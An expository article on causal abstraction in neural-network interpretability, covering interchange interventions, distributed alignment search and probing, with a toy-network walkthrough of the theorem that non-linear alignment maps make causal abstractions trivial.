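# Why hidden states that preserve their input make causal abstractions trivial

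## What is a causal abstraction of a neural network?

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose constants are learned from examples. A person can read all of these constants and still learn almost nothing about how the network reaches its answers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe a network's inner workings as a procedure people can follow, and causal abstraction is one of the field's main formal tools. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when a change inside the algorithm and the corresponding change inside the network always lead to the same output. Researchers then say that the network implements the algorithm.

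The idea also applies outside neural networks. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave a general definition in 2019 for causal models at different levels of detail, and scientists have applied theories of this kind to weather patterns, epidemics and brains. Neural networks suit it unusually well. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that an experimenter can measure and set every internal quantity of a network exactly, which nobody can do with an economy or a brain.

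### A network, an algorithm and a task

A network passes its input $x$ through a series of layers. The first produces a vector $h_1 = f_0(x)$, each later layer computes $h_{\ell+1} = f_\ell(h_\ell)$, and the last turns its vector into probabilities over the possible answers. The network's output is the most probable answer. The vector $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and its coordinates are the activations of individual neurons.

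A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, keeps a separate vector at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). "Hidden state" can therefore mean all the vectors in a layer or just the vector at one token's position. The formal results in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) concern whole layers, while *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) works with a single position.

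In this literature, an algorithm is a small causal model, a graph without loops in which arrows connect input, intermediate and output variables. Each variable takes its value from the variables with arrows into it.

The standard test case is hierarchical equality. Given four items, one checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and the output is yes if those two answers agree. The output is yes for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does. It is no for (A, B, C, C), where only the last pair matches. The psychologist David Premack introduced the task in 1983 to study reasoning about relations between relations. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it and pigeons have not, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses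 it as the first benchmark for a new way of locating variables in networks.

The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. $L$ records whether the first pair matches, $R$ records whether the second pair does, and the output is true if $L$ equals $R$. Other algorithms also solve the task. One computes only $L$ and does the rest in the final step. Another copies the first item into an intermediate variable and does all the comparing in the final step.

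These three algorithms give the same answer on every input, so a network's inputs and outputs alone can't show which of them, if any, describes it. Their answers can differ once we change an intermediate variable. For example, on the input (A, A, B, B), we can replace one intermediate value with the value it would have had on (C, C, B, B). In the algorithm with $L$ and $R$, replacing $L$ changes nothing, since both inputs start with a matching pair, and the answer stays yes. In the copying algorithm, replacing the first item makes it C while the second is still A, so the answer changes to no.

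### One swap, carried out twice

That replacement was an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs a model on two inputs, the base and the source, replaces some internal quantity in the base run with its value from the source run, and lets the computation finish. Many papers call this operation activation patching when it is done on a network.

Here is one on the algorithm, with 0s and 1s as items. The base is (1, 1, 0, 1), so $L$ is true, $R$ is false, and the answer is no. The source is (0, 1, 0, 0), so $L$ is false, $R$ is true, and the answer is also no. Putting the source's $L$ into the base run makes both variables false, so they agree and the answer becomes yes. Neither input gives a yes by itself, so the result cannot come from copying the source's answer.

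For the matching swap we need a network. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues build a very small one by hand, and a version of it goes like this. The first hidden layer has four neurons:

$$\max(0, x_1 - x_2),\quad \max(0, x_2 - x_1),\quad \max(0, x_3 - x_4),\quad \max(0, x_4 - x_3).$$

The first two neurons are both zero exactly when the first two items are equal, and the same holds for the last two neurons and the last two items. If $a$ is the sum of the first two neurons and $b$ is the sum of the last two, the remaining layers compute $\max(0, |a-b| - 0.99(a+b))$. The network outputs yes when this value is zero.

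On the base input, the hidden state is (0, 0, 0, 1), so $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and the final number is 0.01, which means no. On the source input, the hidden state is (0, 1, 0, 0), and the final number is again 0.01. The swap replaces the first two neurons of the base state with those of the source state, which gives (0, 1, 0, 1). Now $a = b = 1$ and the expression inside the maximum is −1.98, so the final number is zero and the network outputs yes, matching the algorithm.

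A single match is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the exercise over many pairs. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of swaps where network and algorithm agree}}{\text{number of swaps tried}}.$$

When the base and the source are always the same input, the swap does nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. The little network above has 16 inputs, so there are 256 base–source pairs, and its IIA over all of them is 100% for either variable. The hand-built network in *Causal Abstraction* uses three shapes instead of two digits, which gives 81 inputs, 6,561 base–source pairs, and 531,441 combinations when separate sources supply $L$ and $R$. Geiger and colleagues checked by computer that the algorithm predicts every outcome.

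In both hand-built networks, each intermediate variable has its own group of neurons, and no neuron belongs to two groups. If this kind of match holds for every intervention on the algorithm, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, even if some neurons belong to no variable. Researchers usually cannot test every intervention on a trained network, and Chang and colleagues caution that a high IIA supports the match on the tested pairs but does not establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

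### Why single neurons are often the wrong place to look

A network can follow an algorithm faithfully and still fail this test, because its neurons need not line up with the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with two neurons. Their network computes "p and q" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1:

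$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

and it answers true when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. The algorithm has one intermediate variable holding p and another holding q.

Suppose $h_1$ stands for p, the base input is (0, 1), and the source input is (1, 1). Replacing the base's p with the source's gives the algorithm two true values, so it outputs true. The corresponding swap in the network changes $h_1$ from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves $h_2$ at 0.94. Their sum, 1.54, is below 1.8, so the network outputs false.

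The swap failed because it left $h_2$ unchanged, and $h_2$ also carries part of the first input. If we rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the match holds in these coordinates. Swapping the first of them and then undoing the rotation gives the state (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, and the network answers true.

Trained networks tend to resemble this example rather than the hand-built ones. Their neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that one neuron helps represent several concepts. Neural network researchers had already observed this in the 1980s.

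### Alignment maps and distributed alignment search

The rotation was an instance of an alignment map: an invertible function $\varphi$ that re-expresses a hidden state in new coordinates, some of which the experimenter assigns to the algorithm's variables. An intervention through $\varphi$ has these steps:

1. Compute the hidden states $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the base and the source.
2. Apply the map to get $\varphi(h_b)$ and $\varphi(h_s)$.
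3. In $\varphi(h_b)$, replace the coordinates that belong to the chosen variable with the same coordinates of $\varphi(h_s)$.
4. Apply $\varphi^{-1}$ to the result, put the new hidden state back into the network, and run the remaining layers.

If step 3 replaces nothing, then $\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(h_b)) = h_b$ and the network behaves as before. The choice of map therefore affects the network's behavior only under intervention. An algorithm is a distributed abstraction of a network if some alignment map, built separately for each layer, makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the network in the new coordinates.

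Nobody can guess the right map for a trained network, so Geiger, Wu and their coauthors proposed finding it by optimisation. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts from a chosen layer and a fixed number of coordinates per variable. The experimenter generates examples, each with a base, one or more sources, and the answer that the algorithm gives after the swap. For each example, DAS performs the matching swap in the network through the current $\varphi$ and measures how far the network's output is from that answer. It then adjusts $\varphi$ by gradient descent, in many small steps that each reduce the error. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed throughout.

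On a network trained for hierarchical equality, the best DAS run reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer for the algorithm with $L$ and $R$. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-aligned map closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. For the algorithm that copies the first item, DAS stayed near 0.5, about chance, so DAS restricted to rotations could rule out a candidate algorithm.

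The training error in DAS depends only on the network's final answer. Any map that produces the right answers after every swap therefore counts as a success, even if the chosen coordinates don't hold the variable's value in any natural form or the network itself never works with that value.

### How much freedom should the map have?

The significance of a successful search depends on which maps are allowed. The identity map, $\varphi(h) = h$, leaves the neurons as they are, so the only choice is which neurons go with which variable. An orthogonal linear map multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that rotates or reflects the space and preserves all lengths and angles. DAS originally searched over these maps. A general invertible linear map may also stretch and shear the space. The broadest class allows any invertible function, which can bend and fold the space and need not be continuous.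 Experiments use reversible neural networks in place of this last class.

Each choice of map is a guess about how networks store information. The identity map suits a network that gives each concept its own neurons. Linear maps suit the linear representation hypothesis, that concepts occupy directions or flat subspaces of the hidden state.

There is a reasonable case for allowing non-linear maps. The definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and in *Causal Abstraction* Geiger and colleagues worry that requiring it would rule out meaningful structure. They cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in layered "onion" representations, which no rotation separates. However, the paper on computational explanation reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly.

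Every orthogonal map is an invertible linear map, and every invertible linear map is an invertible function, so widening the class of maps in this order cannot lower the best achievable IIA. A higher score may then reflect a better description of the network or just a more flexible map.

### Which values may an intervention insert?

The full definition requires agreement under every possible intervention on the algorithm, which is hard to test. Practitioners use a weaker notion that Sutter and colleagues call input-restricted. It allows only interventions whose inserted values come from the model's run on a real input, or from a run that contained an earlier input-restricted intervention. For example, an experimenter may replace a value at layer 1, let the network compute layer 2, and use a resulting layer 2 value in another intervention.

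The rule applies to the inserted values, but the resulting hidden state can still be new. The failed swap in the two-neuron network produced the state (0.60, 0.94). Each number occurs on a real input, but none of the four inputs produces both. The later layers then have to process this recombined state, which would never occur in normal use.

Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild assumptions, if $\varphi$ may be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of every network that solves the task. They assume, among other things, that every layer is input-injective (no two inputs produce the same hidden state) and output-surjective (every possible output comes from some hidden state at that layer).

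An input-injective layer keeps all the information about the input, so the value of any variable that an algorithm might compute from the input can be recovered from the layer's hidden state, even if later layers never use that information. If this unused information is what makes causal abstraction trivial, a rule against touching it would make causal abstraction informative again. But the freedom to write new hidden states might be enough to make it trivial even under that rule.

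## Why can any function of the input be computed from a state that identifies the input?

If no two inputs share a hidden state, a lookup table can map each hidden state back to its input. Any function of the input can then be computed from the recovered input.

Let $h(x)$ be the hidden state for input $x$, and let $v(x)$ be any variable whose value depends on the input. In an input-injective layer, $h$ has an inverse on the states that inputs produce, so

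$$v(x) = v\big(h^{-1}(h(x))\big) = g(h(x)), \qquad g = v \circ h^{-1}.$$

The function $g$ is a lookup table from hidden states to values of $v$. Here are three such tables side by side for the two-neuron network that computes "p and q" in rotated coordinates. The values in the last column represent four coin flips.

| Input (p, q) | Hidden state | p and q | p equals q | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
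| (0, 0) | (0.00, 0.00) | false | true | heads |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | false | false | heads |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | false | false | tails |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | true | true | heads |

The four hidden states differ, so we can use the table to look up a variable's value from the hidden state alone, without the input column. A variable is readable from a hidden state if some function of the state gives the variable's value on every input. Four inputs allow 2⁴ = 16 different two-valued variables, and all 16 are readable here, although the network's answer depends on only one of them. The argument doesn't depend on what the network learned or how it computes.

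### When two inputs share a state

Many layers map some different inputs to the same hidden state, and the lookup argument then works only for some variables. A variable $v$ can be computed from $h$ if and only if $v$ has the same value for all inputs that share a hidden state.

A variable $v$ can be computed from the hidden state $h(x)$ exactly when $v$ has the same value for all inputs that share a hidden state. If $v(x) = g(h(x))$, then $g$ receives the same argument for any two such inputs, so $v$ has the same value for both. Conversely, if $v$ has the same value for all inputs that share a hidden state, we can define $g$ at each hidden state as that value. In an input-injective layer, no two inputs share a hidden state, so every function of the input meets this condition.

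In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) collide because the first two neurons are zero for both. The variable $L$ is true for both pairs, so it can still be computed from this layer. The first item differs between the pairs, so no function of this layer can recover it. This layer therefore lacks a variable needed by the algorithm that copies the first item.

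The two neurons for each pair of items have only three possible joint settings, so the network's 16 inputs produce only nine hidden states. Of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 two-valued variables on those inputs, 2⁹ = 512 can be computed from the layer. If the layer were input-injective, all 65,536 could be computed from it.

### The same condition in bits

Information theory gives a graded version of this. The entropy $H(V)$ of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits. The conditional entropy $H(V \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the hidden state, and the mutual information is the difference:

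$$I(V; h) = H(V) - H(V \mid h).$$

A variable $V$ is readable from the state $h$ on all inputs that can occur exactly when $H(V \mid h) = 0$, or equivalently $I(V; h) = H(V)$. In the equality network, with all 16 inputs equally likely, $L$ has one bit of entropy, and the first layer contains all of it. The first item also has one bit of entropy, but the layer contains only half a bit of information about it, because the state determines the item when the two items in the pair differ and leaves both values equally likely when they match.

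The data-processing inequality limits what later layers can do. Since a layer computes its output from the previous hidden state alone,

$$I(V; h_{\ell+1}) \le I(V; h_\ell).$$

*Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) applies the inequality at every layer of a simple network. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) uses it to prove that, in models that control robots, an early layer together with any later layers holds no more information than the early layer alone. In the equality network, the last number before the answer still holds the full bit about whether $L$ equals $R$ but nothing about $L$ by itself. If every layer is input-injective, the inequality becomes an equality and all layers hold the same information about every variable.

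In a transformer, this applies to the hidden states at all token positions taken together. The state at a single position can gain information about the input in later layers, because attention brings in information from other positions.

### What probing researchers found

Researchers met this problem with probes years before anyone raised it for alignment maps. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. For a time, many researchers took high probe accuracy as evidence that the network had learned the property.

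Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, cast doubt on that. They studied BERT, an early transformer language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the whole sentence. They assumed that no two of these vectors ever coincide, which is input-injectivity again (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved a similar property for text-generating transformers). Let $S$ be the sentence and $T$ the linguistic property. Applying the data-processing inequality twice gives

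$$I(T; S) \ge I(T; \mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I\big(T; \mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T; S).$$

The two ends are equal, so BERT's vectors hold as much information about syntax as the raw sentence does. The same would be true of an untrained network that mapped different inputs to different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we can learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation. Pimentel also co-wrote the triviality theorem for causal abstraction with Sutter and colleagues, who cite this earlier paper for their assumption that layers are input-injective.

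The paper's own measurements show that real probes are far from perfect. In theory, BERT's vectors hold at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText vectors, because a BERT vector determines the word and a fastText vector depends only on the word, not its context. Yet the estimated information was higher for BERT than for fastText in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was lower by about 4% of the total entropy. The probes had too little data to learn the lookup that is possible in theory.

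### Random labels as a check

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already observed that a sufficiently powerful probe can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in its input. To measure how much of a probe's success came from memorising, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same one in every sentence. They trained one probe on the real tags and another of the same design on the random ones. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random tags.

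On the first layer of ELMo, a language model older than BERT, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The scores on real tags are nearly identical, so they don't show that the larger probe was much better at memorising random tags. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its score on random tags to 80.6% and barely changed its score on real ones.

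The check can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity was easier to access there.

Random labels are still used as controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest did better on the real labels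 than on the shuffled ones.

Selectivity seems to measure how much more easily a probe of a given kind can extract the real variable than a random tag. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That can't be quite right for an input-injective layer, where the random tag is as readable as the real one, since both are functions of the input. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74% on random tags even though other tests suggested that it learned little by itself, and questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels.

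Pimentel and colleagues objected to control tasks for a different reason. Pure memorisation is the best way to solve a control task, so a researcher who maximises selectivity picks probes that are bad at memorising. This is a problem because memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured ease of extraction more directly. They calculated how many bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who has only the hidden states. In one version, both sides retrain the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next batch. This saves more bits when the probe can learn a pattern from a few examples than when it must memorise each label separately. For the first layer of ELMo, the probe was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% accurate on random ones, but the real tags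 took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones took 515.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built the limits of the reader into the definition of information. Choose a family $\mathcal{F}$ of allowed predictors, for example all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty is then whatever the best member of the family leaves:

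$$H_{\mathcal{F}}(V \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[h](V)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{F}}(h \to V) = H_{\mathcal{F}}(V) - H_{\mathcal{F}}(V \mid h).$$

Here $f[h](V)$ is the probability that the predictor assigns to the true value, and $H_{\mathcal{F}}(V)$ is the uncertainty left by the best predictor that ignores $h$. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

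Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information with encrypted messages. An intercepted message may contain the enemy's complete plans, so its mutual information with them is high, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing. Decrypting the message adds a great deal of usable information without adding any mutual information.

The variable "p equals q" in the table above behaves the same way. When the four inputs are equally likely, the hidden state contains one bit of information about it. But the four states form a square, with the variable true at two opposite corners and false at the other two, so no straight line separates the true cases from the false ones. A linear classifier can do no better than assign a probability of one half every time, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer keeps both neurons and adds a third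 that is 1 when p and q are both 1, and 0 otherwise, a linear classifier can recover the variable perfectly. The usable information then rises from zero to one bit, while the mutual information stays at one bit.

This is how a deeper layer can improve a probe's score without adding information about the input. Depth can also lower a probe's score. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tested how well linear decoders could reconstruct each layer's input from its output in image networks. In seven of nine networks, the decoders recovered nearly all of the variation at the first layer but only 10% to 40% at the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. Wider, non-linear decoders recovered more wherever a layer had a real bottleneck, so these figures are lower bounds on what the layers retain.

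An inverse can also exist but be slow to compute. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, searched for the tokens that would reproduce the final hidden states of GPT-2, a small language model. With their most thorough settings, they recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly, taking about 27 seconds per token.

Usable information depends on the choice of $\mathcal{F}$, and nobody has found a compelling way to choose it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) offers a partial criterion. Two models with identical outputs and the same kind of linear final step can differ in their last hidden layer only by an affine change of coordinates (a linear map plus a shift), so a family of probes should stay the same under such changes. Linear probes meet this condition, but so do polynomial probes of any fixed degree, so the criterion doesn't determine how complex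 a probe may be. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the amount of training data instead of the family. In their framework, processing can make information more available, and the earlier result that BERT adds nothing holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

Sutter and colleagues think that the probing literature never settled this dispute and that it is recurring over how flexible an alignment map may be.

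### Reading a variable gives no control over the output

A variable can be perfectly readable and have no effect on the network's answer. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives a simple construction. Take a network that computes a representation $h(x)$ and then an output $c(h(x))$. Append any quantity $q(x)$ to the representation and let the rest of the network ignore it:

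$$h^q(x) = (h(x), q(x)), \qquad c^q(u, w) = c(u).$$

The outputs are the same as before on every input. If $q(x)$ is the coin flip from the table, a probe can now read it from a single neuron without error, but setting that neuron to another value never changes the output.

The lookup table also covers only the states that inputs produce, and the two-neuron network's recombined state, (0.60, 0.94), is not among them. We can extend $g$ to make p either true or false at that state, but the later layers will produce the same output either way. To make an algorithm match a network under intervention, an alignment map must therefore both read the algorithm's variables and, after each swap, write a hidden state from which the remaining layers produce the algorithm's answer.

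## How does the triviality proof turn stored information into a complete abstraction?

The proof constructs an alignment map in which every coordinate identifies the network's whole hidden state. After a swap, some coordinates identify the source's state and the others identify the base's, and together they determine the algorithm's answer. The inverse map then turns these coordinates into a hidden state from which the network's remaining layers produce that answer. Sutter and colleagues prove this for networks of any size, but two neurons are enough to show each step.

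### The construction on two bits

The inputs are two bits, $a$ and $b$, and $k = a + 2b$ numbers the four possible inputs from 0 to 3. The hidden state is

$$h = (k,\; a \oplus b),$$

where $a \oplus b$ (XOR) is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The network answers 1 if the second neuron exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. It therefore computes XOR correctly, and its first neuron has no effect on the answer.

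The algorithm computes XOR by first setting $v = a$ and then outputting $v \oplus b$. The network has no XOR step after its hidden layer, because its second neuron already holds the answer. We can still make the network and the algorithm match on every swap.

On the four states that inputs produce, let the alignment map be

$$\varphi(k,\; a \oplus b) = (k, k).$$

The first coordinate belongs to $v$, and the second belongs to no variable. A swap replaces the first coordinate with the source's number $k'$, which gives $(k', k)$. If $k' = k$, nothing has changed and the inverse map returns the original state. For the other pairs, we define

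$$\varphi^{-1}(k', k) = (10 + 4k' + k,\; a' \oplus b),$$

where $a'$ is the source's first bit and $b$ is the base's second bit.

For example, take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), so $k = 2$ and $k' = 3$. The swap turns (2, 2) into (3, 2), and the inverse map turns that into (24, 0). The network outputs 0. The algorithm changes $v$ from 0 to 1 and outputs $1 \oplus 1 = 0$, so the two outputs agree.

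Here are the hidden states that the network receives for all 16 base–source pairs:

| Base (a, b) | Source (0, 0) | Source (1, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (14, 1) | (18, 0) | (22, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (11, 0) | (1, 1) | (19, 0) | (23, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (12, 1) | (16, 0) | (2, 1) | (24, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (13, 1) | (17, 0) | (21, 1) | (3, 0) |

The second number in each cell is also the network's answer. The algorithm outputs the source's first bit when the base has $b = 0$, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1 across the first two rows. When $b = 1$, it outputs the opposite bit, which gives 1, 0, 1, 0. The algorithm's and network's outputs match for all 16 pairs, so the IIA is 100%.

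Inputs produce the four states on the diagonal, and the other twelve are recombined states. Their first numbers are all different, because an invertible map cannot send two coordinate pairs to the same hidden state.

An alignment map must also cover the rest of the plane. The hidden state (0, 1) has no coordinates yet, and no hidden state has the coordinates (11, 0), so we can let $\varphi$ send (0, 1) to (11, 0). Twelve pairings like this are enough, because every other point can map to itself. The resulting function is discontinuous, but the definition doesn't require continuity.

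In each of these swaps, the inverse map, not the network, computes $a' \oplus b$ and puts the result into the second neuron. The network only compares that neuron with 0.5.

The rule that sends each natural state to $(k, k)$ doesn't depend on the algorithm. The algorithm affects only the second number in each of the twelve recombined states, and we can set each of these numbers to 0 or 1 independently. The same network can therefore match any of the $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ patterns of answers to the twelve swaps between different inputs. Each pattern is produced by some algorithm for XOR, such as one that copies $k$ into $v$ and looks up the answer for each combination of $v$ and $k$.

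### The theorem and its five assumptions

Theorem 1 of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* covers any algorithm and any network that meet these conditions:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that we could list them one after another, even if the list never ended. Texts are countable because each is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary.
2. Every layer is input-injective.
3. Every layer is strictly output-surjective. For each possible answer, some hidden state at that layer makes the answer more probable than every other answer.
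4. The algorithm fits into the network. Each variable gets a coordinate of its own, in a later layer than the variables it depends on, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same answer as the algorithm on every input.

The algorithm is then an input-restricted distributed abstraction of the network.

Some of these conditions exclude real cases. Sutter and colleagues train an equality network whose inputs are vectors of real numbers, which are not countable. Under the fourth condition, an algorithm with a chain of ten intermediate variables, each computed from the one before, needs at least ten hidden layers. The fifth limits "any algorithm" to algorithms for the task that the network solves. This limit is hard to avoid because swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so a network that gets that input wrong will disagree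 with the algorithm under any map.

Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, connect the theorem to an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. They treated each state of the object as an undivided whole and placed few constraints on the mapping from object to program. David Chalmers replied that the program's parts must correspond to parts of the object that have matching causal relations. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, and the theorem shows that networks can meet it trivially if the mapping is unconstrained. Geiger and colleagues also suggest reading the proof constructively, as a recipe for controlling a network according to any suitable algorithm.

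### How the proof goes through the layers

The proof defines the alignment map by induction, one layer at a time from the input to the output. If three conditions hold at one layer, they can also be made to hold at the next.

1. The coordinate that belongs to a variable determines that variable's value.
2. After any allowed swaps up to and including this layer, the remaining layers give the algorithm's answer.
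3. The spare coordinates determine the values of all variables in earlier layers.

The map is the identity at the input. The first condition holds because the algorithm and the network receive the same input, the second holds because the network solves the task, and the third requires nothing because there are no earlier layers. The map is also the identity at any layer that contains none of the algorithm's variables. Such a layer only has to preserve the information it receives, which injectivity guarantees.

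The proof starts with the arriving states at a layer with variables, which are all the states that can reach the layer from some input, with or without swaps in earlier layers. Every inserted value comes from a run on some input, so finitely many choices from a countable list specify any combination of swaps. There are therefore countably many arriving states. This step relies on the interventions being input-restricted, so the proof doesn't cover swaps that insert arbitrary numbers.

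We can therefore number the arriving states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let $\varphi$ map each state to a vector with that state's number in every coordinate. The proof requires only that no two arriving states share a value in any coordinate, as with the pairs $(k, k)$ in the two-bit example. Each coordinate then determines the whole state. Because the layers are injective, the state determines the values of the algorithm's variables, by the same lookup argument that applies to probes, so the first and third conditions hold.

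In the proof, each activation is a real number with unlimited precision. On an actual computer, a 16-bit activation has at most 65,536 possible values, so one coordinate could distinguish no more than that many states, and a variable might need several coordinates.

The proof then handles swaps at this layer. After a swap, each replaced coordinate identifies the source state that supplied it, and the spare coordinate still identifies the base state because no swap replaces it. Together, these coordinates determine the value of every variable up to this layer, and hence the algorithm's answer, $y^*$. The inverse map must send the mixed coordinates to a hidden state that leads to $y^*$, isn't an arriving state, and isn't already assigned to another mixture.

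Strict output-surjectivity guarantees more than enough such states. Let $h^*$ be a state for which $y^*$ has the highest probability, $m_1$, and let $m_2$ be the second-highest probability. If every probability changes by less than $(m_1 - m_2)/2$, $y^*$ still has the highest. Because the layers are continuous functions, this holds for all states within some small distance of $h^*$. That ball contains uncountably many states, and removing the arriving states, which are countable, still leaves uncountably many. The mixtures are countable too, so each can have a state of its own, which satisfies the second condition.

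The map still has to cover every remaining point. Sutter and colleagues pair these points by following chains of states backwards through the inverse map. With infinitely many states, such a chain could go on forever, but a counting argument avoids this problem. The construction has used only countably many hidden states and countably many coordinate vectors, so equally many of each remain and a one-to-one pairing between them exists.

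For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof needs slightly more than input-injectivity. Suppose one swap happens at layer 3 and another at layer 5. The state written at layer 3 must still be identifiable at layer 5, even though no input produces it. The layers in between must therefore be injective on these written states too.

In the general proof, as in the two-bit example, the map itself computes the algorithm. The inverse map identifies the base and the sources, computes the algorithm's answer, and selects a hidden state that makes the network output that answer. This requires perfect knowledge of both the hidden states and the later layers, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that the map exists, but not that it can be learned from data.

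### Why stored information is not enough

The map reads information from one place and writes an answer in another, even if the network doesn't connect them. In the two-bit network, the first neuron identifies the input, but only the second affects the answer.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues distinguish two roles that a direction in activation space can play. A discriminative direction separates inputs that have some property from those that don't. Moving the hidden state along a steering direction changes the output predictably. In the two-bit network, the first neuron is a discriminative direction for $b$, since $k$ exceeds 1.5 exactly when $b = 1$. The second neuron is a steering direction. No straight line separates the states with $a = 0$ from those with $a = 1$, so reading $a$ requires a non-linear map.

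Input-injectivity guarantees only that the input can be read from the hidden state. Two networks can both have the hidden state $(k, 0)$, where $k$ identifies the input, and answer 0 on every input. One would answer 1 if its second neuron exceeded 0.5, which never happens in normal use, while the other answers 0 for every possible hidden state. Both are input-injective, and no probe could tell their hidden states apart.

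Another algorithm sets $v = a$ and outputs 1 if $v$ differs from $a$. Without an intervention, it also always outputs 0. Under swaps, it outputs 1 whenever the source and base have different first bits, which is true of 8 of the 16 pairs. For the first network, the inverse map can write a 1 into the second neuron on those 8 pairs, so the network matches the algorithm on all 16. The second network differs from the first only in how it responds to hidden states that no input produces. None of its hidden states produces the answer 1, so no alignment map can make it match the algorithm on more than 8 pairs.

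Output-surjectivity rules out networks like the second one, but the other assumptions often already guarantee most of what it provides. If an answer is correct for some input, a network that solves the task gives that answer from the state this input produces. Unless there is a tie, the network also gives that answer from all states close enough to that one, and the map can write into those states. Output-surjectivity is then needed only for answers that come up solely under intervention, like the 1 in this example.

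For many transformers, the assumption comes down to a condition on the last layer. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, study blocks of the form

$$g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x,$$

where LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, and $f$ is any continuous function. They prove that such a block can produce every vector. Roughly, because of the normalisation, $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ never exceeds some size $M$. To produce a target $y$, we need an $x$ with $x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. The right-hand side always lies within distance $M$ of $y$, so it maps the ball of that radius around $y$ into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a solution.

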